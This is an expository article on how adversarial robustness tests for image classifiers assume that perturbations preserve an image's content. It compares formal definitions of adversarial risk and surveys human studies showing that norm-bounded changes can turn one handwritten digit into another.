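# Measuring whether a perturbation changes the semantic content of an image

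## What counts as a change of content, and why does robustness testing depend on it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a label such as "horse" or "truck". A 28-by-28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit is 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph is 3,072 numbers, because each pixel needs separate values for red, green and blue. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled examples.

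A perturbation δ is a change to an image x, written as a list of numbers, one for each entry of x. Adding it to x gives the altered image x + δ. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a perturbation too faint for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. Robustness testing measures how often this happens. The tester alters an image, runs the model again and counts a changed answer as a mistake.

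Counting a model's errors on altered images is fair only if the alterations did not change the images' semantic content. An image's semantic content is the part of what it shows that matters to the task. For a classifier, that is whatever determines the correct label. If an alteration turns a horse into a deer, a model that then answers "deer" is correct.

### How the tests work

Robustness tests cap the size of a perturbation at a limit, written ε. That size is measured with a norm, a rule that reduces the list of pixel changes to a single number. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, regardless of how many others changed.

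An attack is a search, within the permitted limit, for a perturbation that makes the model fail. An attacker who can see inside the network can use calculus to guide the search. For every pixel, the attacker computes whether a little more brightness would raise or lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. The attacker then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the edge of the permitted range, and repeats the process.

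Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. The trainer attacks the training images as they come up and trains the network to give the original labels anyway. In symbols, it seeks the network settings θ that minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where f_θ is the network and L the loss. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of the common ten-step version at nine times that of an ordinary training step. The attacker in this formula may choose any δ within the limit, but y never moves. Whatever the picture has become, the network learns to call it by its old name.

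Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation. Nobody can search every perturbation, so testers run strong attacks and count the images the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the usual test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks in sequence, three of which use the network's gradients and one of which uses only the model's outputs.

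RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. In the ℓ∞ norm, it limits perturbations to 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 photographs, and to 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench lists one model with 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% under an attack tailored to that model.

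### The premise behind the score

Bunzel's top model classifies 93.6% of images correctly, but only 75.28% under attack. The usual reading is that the model failed on all of the roughly 18 images in every hundred that make up the difference. That reading assumes that every altered image keeps its true label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption openly. Testers typically choose the set of allowed perturbations so that it holds, and RobustBench takes its values of ε from earlier literature on the understanding that the label "should stay the same". The score is calculated without checking whether it does. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this approach "label propagation", in which a person labels one image and that label is applied to every other image within ε of it.

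A perturbation that changes an image's content can be smaller than one that preserves it. Suppose every pixel of a handwritten 1 on a 28 by 28 grid is brightened by 0.1. The ℓ2 size of this perturbation is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, and the image is still a 1, on a slightly greyer background. (Pixels already at full white cannot brighten, so if the 1 has forty of those, the size falls to 2.73.) Painting a short bar of seven white pixels at the top of the original 1 turns it into a 7, but the ℓ2 size of that change is only √7, or about 2.65. Any ℓ2 limit loose enough to allow the brightening therefore also allows the bar.

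Counting changed pixels is even more misleading, giving 784 for the brightening and 7 for the bar. The ℓ∞ norm ranks the two correctly, with 0.1 for the brightening and 1 for the bar. But shifting the digit 1 sideways by a single pixel can turn pixels along its edge from black to white. The shift then has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the same as the bar, although the digit has not changed.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an image of a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The overly robust models they describe still classify the changed image as a 3. They also replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. When they added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original photograph, the noise was imperceptible.

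A model can therefore fail in two ways. In a sensitivity error it changes its answer although the content has not changed. In an invariance error it keeps its answer although the content has changed. Set against what a robustness test records, the possible outcomes for the 1 look like this:

| The perturbation | The model | Fair verdict | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves a 1 | still answers "1" | correct | correct |
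| leaves a 1 | switches to "7" | sensitivity error | wrong |
| makes a 7 | still answers "1" | invariance error | correct |
| makes a 7 | switches to "7" | correct | wrong |

The test scores the bottom two rows backwards. In the last row, a model loses a point for correctly changing its answer when the content changed. This mistake has the more visible effect on the score because the attacker searches for changed answers. The invariance error goes undetected because the test counts an unchanged answer as robust. Adversarial training can encourage this error. Tramèr and colleagues found on handwritten digits that models trained to withstand larger perturbations made more invariance errors.

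### Visible, natural, still correctly labelled

People often conflate three questions about perturbations: whether a person can see the change, whether the result looks like a natural image, and whether the original label is still correct. Only the third affects whether a robustness test was fair.

When people decide the labels, a change that nobody can see does not change an image's label, but many visible changes don't either. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past an automated copyright filter. The pirates can crop the picture heavily or film it off a television screen, and their viewers can still plainly see the fight. Visibility is also hard to measure, since it depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to look closely.

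Whether an image looks natural doesn't settle its label either. A photograph of a person in a good disguise looks natural, but it has lost the content a system needs to recognise that person. People can also agree about what an odd image shows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently assigned different labels. The pictures need not look natural. Yet when 60 people chose between the two disputed labels, the majority vote of the other participants predicted a given person's choice at least 85% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the pictures, each scored on those made to produce disagreement between it and another model, did so 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

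What counts as content depends on the task. If a red car in a photograph is repainted blue, a system that identifies makes of car should give the same answer, but one that sorts paint by color should give a different answer. Gilmer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an attacker whose image must still show a particular person and one whose image need only show some cat. Replacing one tabby with another preserves the label "cat" but not a label that identifies the individual animal. We can therefore judge whether a perturbation changed an image's content only after specifying which labels matter.

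### Why people judge, and why they cannot judge everything

Researchers usually ask a panel of people whether the content has changed, because the correct label of an everyday photograph is the one people would give it, and no instrument can show that they are wrong. But panels are slow and cost money. Reznik and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes with 203 judgments each, or roughly six seconds a judgment. At that rate, sixty sessions cost $240. They gave ten judgments per image, at about 24 cents an image.

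At that price, a tester could have people check the final images an attack produces. Checking one for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 would cost around $2,400 per model. Having people judge every candidate image during the attack would cost far more. The settings that Croce and Hein chose for AutoAttack allow 100 steps for one of its parts, 900 each for two parts that try nine wrong labels in turn, and 5,000 queries for the last, which adds up to as many as 6,900 candidates per test image. At six seconds per candidate, one person would need more than eleven hours to judge them all, and ten-person panels for the whole test set would cost about $16 million. This is why a formula or a model that could replace the panel is appealing. Pixel limits are the crudest such substitute.

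### The dispute over the rules

Gilmer and colleagues argued against pixel limits in 2018. They found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may add any perturbation up to ε in some norm. Many of the papers justified these rules on security grounds, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need a change that nobody could detect. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

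They also reported that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy had proposed the norm-limited score as an easily evaluated toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to harder ones. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 critique. The solutions had not carried over. The best defence then known for handwritten digits withstood ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but it failed on every image once attackers rewrote the background pixels and left the digit alone. Raising the limit, ε, does not fix this, because a limit wide enough to cover such harmless changes also includes images of other digits.

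Croce and colleagues answered in part, two years later, that robustness to small perturbations is necessary even if it is not sufficient, and that it has benefits outside security, such as making models easier to interpret. The point about necessity is fair as long as perturbations within the limit preserve the label. Gilmer and colleagues wanted measures tied to content instead, but acknowledged that "there is no obvious function" for determining whether a transformation preserves content. The best measures of image similarity relied on deep neural networks, whose own robustness was in doubt.

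Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that robustness in vision is a small version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People can tell a cat from a dog but can't write down the rule they use, so engineers convey it through examples. The resulting network labels almost every ordinary image as people would, but it also has failures that are too rare to turn up by chance and numerous enough that anyone who searches will find one. People convey human values to machines in much the same indirect way, and Fort expects the same sort of failures there. Vision should be the easier case because its task is narrow and its benchmarks are settled.

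Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the mismatch in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence. These images vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, whereas natural photographs of one class vary along 10 or 20. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to every picture, so a small change to a picture of a dog can produce an image that the network calls a cat. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut the robust accuracy of Fort's own defense on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

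The argument assumes that perturbations that mislead a network do not change how people read the image, and Fort doubts that any small change could make a person misread a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues give a counterexample, a CIFAR-10 horse that people no longer call a horse after AutoAttack has altered it within the standard limit. A network that drops the label "horse" for that image may be agreeing with human vision. Only images whose content survived the attack can support the case for a deep mismatch between networks and human vision, and those images cannot be identified from robust accuracy alone.

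## How can a change of content be defined precisely?

To decide whether an attack on an image has worked, a tester compares the model's answer on the altered image with a reference answer. Published definitions differ on what the reference answer should be. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts these definitions into three groups.

Write h(x) for a classifier's answer on an image x, c(x) for the correct label, and x' for the altered image x + δ. The function c stands for a labelling oracle, an idealised judge that gives every image its correct label. An attack succeeds if some x' within the pixel limit ε meets the chosen condition:

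- Prediction change: h(x') ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer differs from the one it gave before.
- Corrupted instance: h(x') ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct label of the original image.
- Error region: h(x') ≠ c(x'). The answer differs from the correct label of the altered image.

The risk under each definition is the share of test images on which an attack can succeed. Robust accuracy, the score that RobustBench reports, is one minus the corrupted-instance risk. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original images correctly and no perturbation within the limit changes an image's correct label.

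The terminology varies. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the limit. Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the field has no universally agreed definition.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a fourth definition. It adds a reference classifier g, which for vision tasks is human sight. A perturbation counts against the model only if

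h(x) = g(x), g(x') = g(x) and h(x') ≠ g(x).

A perturbation counts as causing an error only if the model and the reference give the same answer for the original image, and the perturbation then changes the model's answer but not the reference's. If the reference's answer changes too, the model is not penalized for changing its own. If the model was already wrong about the original, that mistake counts toward the ordinary error rate.

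### A perfect classifier that fails the test

The differences appear even when an "image" is a single number x. Let the correct label be 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The classifier is perfect, so h and c are the same function. The test point is 0.1, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.2.

Suppose the attacker moves it to −0.05. The classifier now outputs 0, which is correct. It output 1 before, so the attack succeeds under the prediction-change definition. The original label was also 1, so the attack also succeeds under the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, no attack can succeed, because h and c never differ. Under the reference-classifier definition, the move doesn't count, because the output of a correct reference classifier also changes.

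Two other classifiers are worse. One always answers 1. The other switches from 0 to 1 at 0.05 instead of 0, so the attacker can make it answer 0 by moving the point to 0.02, where the correct label is still 1.

| Definition | Perfect classifier | Always answers 1 | Switches at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | vulnerable | robust | vulnerable |
| Corrupted instance | vulnerable | robust | vulnerable |
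| Error region | robust | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Reference classifier | robust | robust | vulnerable |

Only the error-region definition gives the right result in all three cases. Under the reference-classifier definition, the perfect classifier has no errors, but neither does the classifier that always answers 1, because the definition excludes every perturbation that changes the content. It therefore covers sensitivity errors but not invariance errors.

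The effect on a score can be large. Suppose the test points fall evenly between −1 and 1. If the attacker can move points by 0.2, a fifth of them can be pushed across the boundary at zero, so the perfect classifier has a robust accuracy of 80%. If the attacker can move points by 0.6, its robust accuracy falls to 40%, while the classifier that always answers 1 scores 50%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the limiting case, where the attacker can reach every possible input and the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk gives the same answer to everything. Pydi and Jog point out that this risk can reach zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

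Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the input is a row of zeros and ones and the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any single entry changes the correct label, so an attacker who can flip one entry reduces the correct rule's robust accuracy to zero.

Prediction change can also make a bad classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the form "answer yes if every switch on this list is on", with the switches set at random. Suppose the true list has three switches and the classifier has learned a list of 100. By their formulas, an attacker needs 50 flips on average to change the classifier's answer. Yet four flips are always enough to make the answer wrong. Turning on the three switches that matter makes the correct answer "yes", and the classifier almost always still answers "no".

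### What each definition needs to know

To check for prediction change, a tester only needs to run the model. The corrupted-instance definition also needs the correct label of each original image, which test sets already include. The other two definitions need a correct label for every altered image the attacker might produce. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) make the same division in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, and add that an altered image may lie outside the natural data, where a correct label may not be available.

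Collecting more labelled photographs doesn't fix this, as an argument by Gourdeau and colleagues shows. Suppose two particular pixels match in every natural image, and the true label could be determined by either the first pixel or the second. These two rules agree on every natural image, so no number of labelled photographs can show which one is right. The rules disagree once an attacker flips one of the two pixels, and however a classifier labels the altered images, its error-region risk is at least one half under one of the rules. Someone has to look at the altered images to decide which rule is right.

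Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, tried to avoid the problem by giving each image its own limit. A model must keep its answer constant around an image only as far as the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for a given source of data, does. For the test point 0.1 that distance is 0.1, so the perfect classifier passes. They also showed that, for some data with cleanly separated classes, setting a single fixed limit slightly too high makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

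The Bayes classifier for photographs is unknown, so Chowdhury and Urner instead use the distance to the nearest training example with a different label, multiplied by a constant. A constant of at most one half guarantees that the model is never required to give the same image two labels. The resulting distance can still be too large. If an example at 0.1 is labelled 1 and the nearest example labelled 0 is at −0.3, half the distance between them is 0.2. The model must then output 1 all the way down to −0.1, and the perfect classifier fails again. More examples would reduce this error, but the sample size in their guarantee for a nearest-neighbour classifier grows faster than exponentially with the number of pixel values.

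The reference-classifier definition has a different weakness, since it is only as good as its reference classifier, g. Suggala and colleagues proved that if g is a Bayes classifier, training for accuracy and robustness together still produces a Bayes classifier, so the two goals don't conflict. If g is flawed, the robustness term pulls the model towards those flaws, and giving the term more weight strengthens the pull. This matters for any plan to use a neural network to judge whether content has changed.

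### Flip rates and the assumption inside them

Testers who have no labels at all usually fall back on prediction change. A current example is DeepBench, a framework for testing image models in specialised settings such as satellite imaging and factory inspection. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, define its label flip probability as

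FP(x) = average over θ of [h(T(x, θ)) ≠ h(x)],

where T is an alteration such as blur or rotation, θ is its settings, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

The formula contains no correct label because its derivation assumes that the alterations "do not alter the output", and so that the content stays the same. DeepBench's users describe the setting in words, and the language model GPT-4o then picks suitable alterations from a fixed list. Koddenbrock and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times per setting and took the majority choice. To check the choices, they wrote rules for which alterations each setting should always or never include. Rain, for example, belongs in driving but not in medical scans. GPT-4o's choices satisfied every rule. This shows that the alterations are plausible for the setting, but plausible alterations can still change the content, for example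 when a realistic amount of rain hides a pedestrian.

DeepBench's medical task is to distinguish eight kinds of scan. One of its alterations is elastic warping, and a slightly warped knee X-ray is still a knee X-ray. If the task were to grade arthritis from the gap between the bones, the same warping could change the correct grade.

Koddenbrock and colleagues also compared flip rates with accuracy for three models in six settings. Accuracy fell as flips rose, with correlations from −0.79 to −1.00. These correlations can't test whether the alterations preserved the images' content, because both measures assume that they did. The study scored the altered images against the original labels, so if a blur wipes out an object and the model changes its answer, both measures count the change as a failure.

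*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) states that a model's accuracy on altered images is at least its accuracy on clean images, minus the share of its answers that flip, minus the share of correct labels that change. For example, if a model is right on 94% of clean images and flips its answer on 10% of altered ones, it must be right on at least 84% of the altered images if no correct labels changed, and at least 79% if 5% did. Calculating this bound therefore requires the clean accuracy and the share of changed labels as well as the flip rate.

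Another approach is to allow only alterations that seem unlikely to change the content. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, uses crops, background masks, slight rotations and mild brightness changes. The reasoning is that a crop which still contains the evidence cannot change the right answer. But a simple heuristic proposes the crops, so somebody has to check whether each one kept the evidence. The study also includes a useful control, which removes the evidence on purpose. The model's support for the correct answer should then fall. If it doesn't, the model wasn't relying on the evidence.

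Counting changed concepts instead of changed labels doesn't remove the assumption either. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tests classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts and then derive the label from them. It reports a prediction flip rate and a concept flip rate, which is the average number of concepts whose predicted state changes. The concept flip rate counts both concepts that the image generator changed and unchanged concepts that the classifier got wrong.

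### Definitions without a single correct label

The definitions so far use either one correct label per image or no labels. Three others replace the single label with something more informative.

One uses the spread of human answers. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, wanted a definition for attacks that obey no pixel limit, such as recolouring an object. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of human annotators who give image x the label y. A successful attack must meet three conditions:

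1. The most common human label is the same for x and x'.
2. The model's answer on x' differs from that label.
3. People's average rating of how modified x' looks is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for unaltered images.

Only condition 1 concerns content. Condition 3 concerns visibility and compares altered images with the dataset they came from. A grainy altered image therefore meets condition 3 if the dataset is grainy too.

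Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, do without labels for content and use a probability distribution around the original image. They begin with an ordinary attack, which looks for an image that is close to the original and that the classifier assigns to some target label. They rewrite this as sampling from a product of two distributions:

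p_adv(x') ∝ p_vic(x') · p_dis(x').

The factor p_vic is high where the attacked classifier favours the target label, and p_dis is high where x' resembles the original image x. If resemblance is measured by squared ℓ2 distance, then p_dis is proportional to exp(−k‖x' − x‖²) for a constant k, which is a bell curve centred on x.

An ℓ2 limit is thus an implicit theory of meaning, and it is a poor one. Adding the bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 changes the image less in ℓ2 distance than slightly brightening the whole image does, so the bell curve gives the 7 a higher probability of sharing the original's meaning than the brightened 1.

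Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model, a network that learns a distribution from examples and can generate new images from it. For digits, they make many copies of the original, each shifted, rotated or slightly distorted in ways they "subjectively believe" keep its meaning, and train the model on those copies. For photographs, they take a large pretrained generator and train it further on the single original. Both methods require a separate model for each image, which they acknowledge is slow.

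They checked the digits with 1,800 altered images and five annotators, who recognised the original digit in 92.6% of cases. The figure was 88.4% for an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, after they had tuned every method to about 90%. For photographs, annotators saw the original and altered versions together and had to pick out the altered one. They chose wrongly in 25% to 31% of pairs, depending on a setting, whereas guessing would give 50%. This test measures how visible the change is but doesn't show whether the original label still applies.

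The third definition relies on the fact that natural images of one class fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Mathematicians call such a sheet a manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, consider altered images that stay on the manifold. Such an image x' is a fair test of a classifier h on label y if

h(x') ≠ y, but p(y | x') > p(y' | x') for every other label y',

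where p is the true distribution of images and labels. The classifier has changed its answer although y is still the most probable label.

Because p is unknown, Stutz and colleagues approximate it. For each class, they train an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. The attacker then changes the code instead of the pixels. A decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s, so the label should stay the same. A person could describe the resulting changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. The decoders are imperfect, though, and some of their output, such as one misshapen letter A, falls outside the true manifold.

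They also measured how far ordinary pixel attacks move images off the manifold, using letters from 1,000 computer fonts, for which the rule that generates the images is known exactly. The closest point on the manifold to an attacked image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image directly away from the manifold rather than along it towards another letter. This is some evidence that the attacks didn't change the content, but it is weakened by the search for the closest point, which held the letter and font fixed and so could never have returned a different letter.

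Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) use a similar idea in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* but do not compare labels. They treat a learned code as the meaning of an image and require the codes of x and x' to be close. Whether the content has changed then depends on which distance is used and what the code retains.

### Three hard cases

Ambiguous images are a problem for any definition based only on the most common label. Fazlija and colleagues assume that each original has exactly one correct label, because otherwise an attacker could claim success by pushing the model from one valid label to another. This assumption does not cover the altered image. Suppose all of 100 annotators read the original as a 1, but after the attack 51 see a 1 and 49 see a 7. Condition 1 still holds, even though the image has lost much of what made it a 1. The definition of Stutz and colleagues has the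 same weakness, since a label with a probability of 51% is still chosen over one with 49%.

Zhang and colleagues' method can handle an ambiguous original because it defines the distribution around the image itself, regardless of what people would call it. But the method can produce ambiguous images, because sampling from a product favours images that have high probability under both factors. With the bell curve as p_dis, they found traces of both the original digit and the target in the results, and p_dis does not identify such images as ambiguous.

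Annotators need an option outside the list of classes for images with no valid label, such as one that an attack has reduced to static. If they must choose a digit, even static will have a most common label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore let the oracle return ⊥, a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label. In their experiments, a new label counted only if at least 70% of the people asked agreed on it.

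Even so, neither of their definitions properly handles images whose content has been erased. An invariance error requires the altered image to have a different valid label, so a model that still answers "3" after the attack has erased the digit makes no such error. Their definition of a sensitivity error depends only on the model's answer and assumes that the label survived, so it counts an error when the model stops answering "3" because the digit is gone. A fair test would exclude the image or reward the model for declining to answer.

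Static can be identified by its distance from the manifold, since it lies far from the images of every class, but many images that anyone can read also lie off the manifold. In the handwritten characters that Stutz and colleagues used, certain background pixels never vary, so turning one of them grey takes an image off the manifold. The comparison of p(y | x') with p(y' | x') is also undefined off the manifold, because both come from dividing zero by zero. The definition therefore cannot be applied to ordinary pixel attacks, which Stutz and colleagues found leave the manifold. Chowdhury and Urner's version of the Bayes classifier gives each point off the manifold the label of the closest class, which again requires a distance that tracks content.

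The definitions disagree most about changes within a class. If one tabby cat replaces another, the content is unchanged for Fazlija and colleagues because the human labels stay the same, and for Stutz and colleagues because the new picture is still on the manifold of cats. Under a distribution fitted to shifted and rotated copies of the old cat, the content has changed, because the new cat would get a low probability. Counting this as a change of content suits only tasks that tell individual animals apart. Even for those tasks, the distribution would also give static a low probability, so it cannot distinguish a picture of a different cat from one with no cat in it.

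### Label change and graded change

Robust accuracy is a count, so it needs a yes-or-no judgment for each image. Human answers shift by degrees, and a yes-or-no rule discards the size of the shift. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one graded alternative, for text. It treats a change of wording as preserving meaning if the probabilities of the possible interpretations stay close in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities.

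For image labels, total variation handles the hard cases better than checking whether the most common label has changed. When votes for a 1 over a 7 move from 100–0 to 51–49, the total variation is 0.49, even though the most common label is the same. A move from 51–49 to 49–51 changes the most common label, but the total variation is only 0.02. If "none of these" is one of the options, the total variation is also large when an image fades into static.

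A graded measure has its own drawbacks. Someone must decide how much change is too much, and the robustness score depends on that decision. Small changes also add up. Twenty-five steps of 0.02 can move half the votes, so a tester must compare each altered image with the original rather than with the previous step. Estimating a difference of 0.02 also takes far more annotators than finding the most common label.

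For most tests of classifiers, then, the label is the better target, provided that people can answer "none" and the tester excludes images on which they disagree. Graded measures are more useful for finding those images, and for tasks such as describing a scene, where no short list of labels covers the content.

### What people still supply

The definitions that use no human labels for the altered images still depend on earlier human decisions. DeepBench needs its list of alterations and a description of the setting. Stutz and colleagues need a class label for every training image, because without labels the decoder could turn a 5 into a 6. Zhang and colleagues need a list of transformations that somebody believes are harmless. If that list allows rotation by any angle, the distribution around a 6 will also cover 9s.

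Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that fully agrees with the oracle would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so using a general-purpose distance in place of such choices only shifts the difficulty to building the distance.

Researchers also use human judgments to choose an attack's settings. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each digit attack until about 90% of its images kept their original meaning. To do the same for a new dataset, a tester first needs people to look at a sample of the images and report what they show.

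## How often do pixel limits let the content change?

A pixel limit is too loose for an image if at least one perturbation within it changes the image's content. A robustness score can still be valid under such a limit, because the attack used to compute it may never find such a perturbation. For handwritten digits, researchers have mostly tested the limits themselves, by deliberately trying to change the content and counting how often they succeed. For colour photographs, Bartoldson and colleagues counted how often a standard attack changes the content as a side effect.

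### Turning one digit into another

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that does not use the model under test. The attack searches for a small change to a digit that will make people read it as a different one. The paper uses MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only dataset on which researchers considered robustness close to solved.

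The ℓ0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, works like this:

1. Take the training digits of every other class. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%.
2. Find the version closest to the original. For an 8, this might be a slightly turned 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the range from black to white, and group these pixels into clusters.
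4. Copy different combinations of clusters from the 3 onto the 8, and use a generative model's likelihood scores to choose among the results.

The last two steps discard differences that don't matter, such as a 3 sitting slightly lower than the 8, and halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

In the simpler ℓ∞ version, the target comes from a class that resembles the original (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4), and every pixel moves towards the target as far as the limit allows.

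Forty raters then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new label. All raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so any disagreement about the altered digits comes from the alterations.

Tramèr and the same four colleagues published a fuller version in 2020. It added a wider ℓ∞ limit and 50 digits that one team member altered by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

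| Limit | Method | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The first two rows are probably a little high. The 2020 text reports that, under the 70% rule, 55 of the 100 ℓ0 images changed label, 34 kept their label and 18 produced no agreement, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. They also give 14 rather than 21 for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3. The larger numbers probably include images for which the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% of raters agreed on it.

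The jump from 26% to 88% for handmade images makes sense because nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to black (0) or white (1). With a limit of 0.3, the attacker can fade an old stroke to 0.7 and brighten a new one to 0.3, but the old stroke is still more than twice as bright. With a limit of 0.4, the two strokes are at 0.6 and 0.4, and a careful editor can make people see the new digit. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

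### How robust models label the changed digits

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the limit can change the model's answer on a given image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST model that provably keeps the correct original label for at least 87% of the test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the model on their 100 automated images at that limit. It gave the original label for 96 of them but agreed with the human raters on only 63. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with the raters 12% of the time. A model that missed every change would agree with them about as often, since people saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong for the images in which people saw a new digit.

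Other defended models had the same problem. Binary-ABS, which classifies digits by how well a generative model of each class fits them, keeps the original label on 60% of test digits under ordinary attacks at a limit of 0.4. On the automatically generated images whose label had changed at that limit, its labels matched people's 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network.

The comparison with undefended networks is less reliable than it looks because it depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2020 paper, the undefended network's labels match people's on 80% of the changed ℓ0 images, well above the rate for all five defended models. In the 2019 report, the undefended network matches on only 54%, while the defended models' scores are the same as in 2020, so two of them score slightly higher than it does. The samples are also small. At a limit of 0.3, only 21 images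 had changed label, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images.

A second experiment is more convincing because it varies only the limit used in adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, raising this limit from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training limit, the less often the network agreed with people about the changed digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

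The benefit of adversarial training also ends at smaller perturbations than the harm does. A network trained at 0.3 keeps its answer on 92% of digits when attacked at 0.3, but on only 7% when attacked at 0.4. Even a network trained at 0.2 is worse than an undefended one at recognising digits that somebody has changed by 0.3 or more.

### Why training for robustness had this effect

Jacobsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If the original digit is already black and white, changing its pixels by less than 0.5 doesn't affect what the rest of the classifier receives, so the classifier is extremely robust to such changes. But an attacker can use changes of just under 0.5 to fade a 1 and draw a faint 4 over it. People see the 4, but the first step turns the image back into the original 1.

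Adversarial training pushes a network towards the same behaviour whenever the perturbation limit is larger than the distance to the nearest image of another class. This does not ruin the network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

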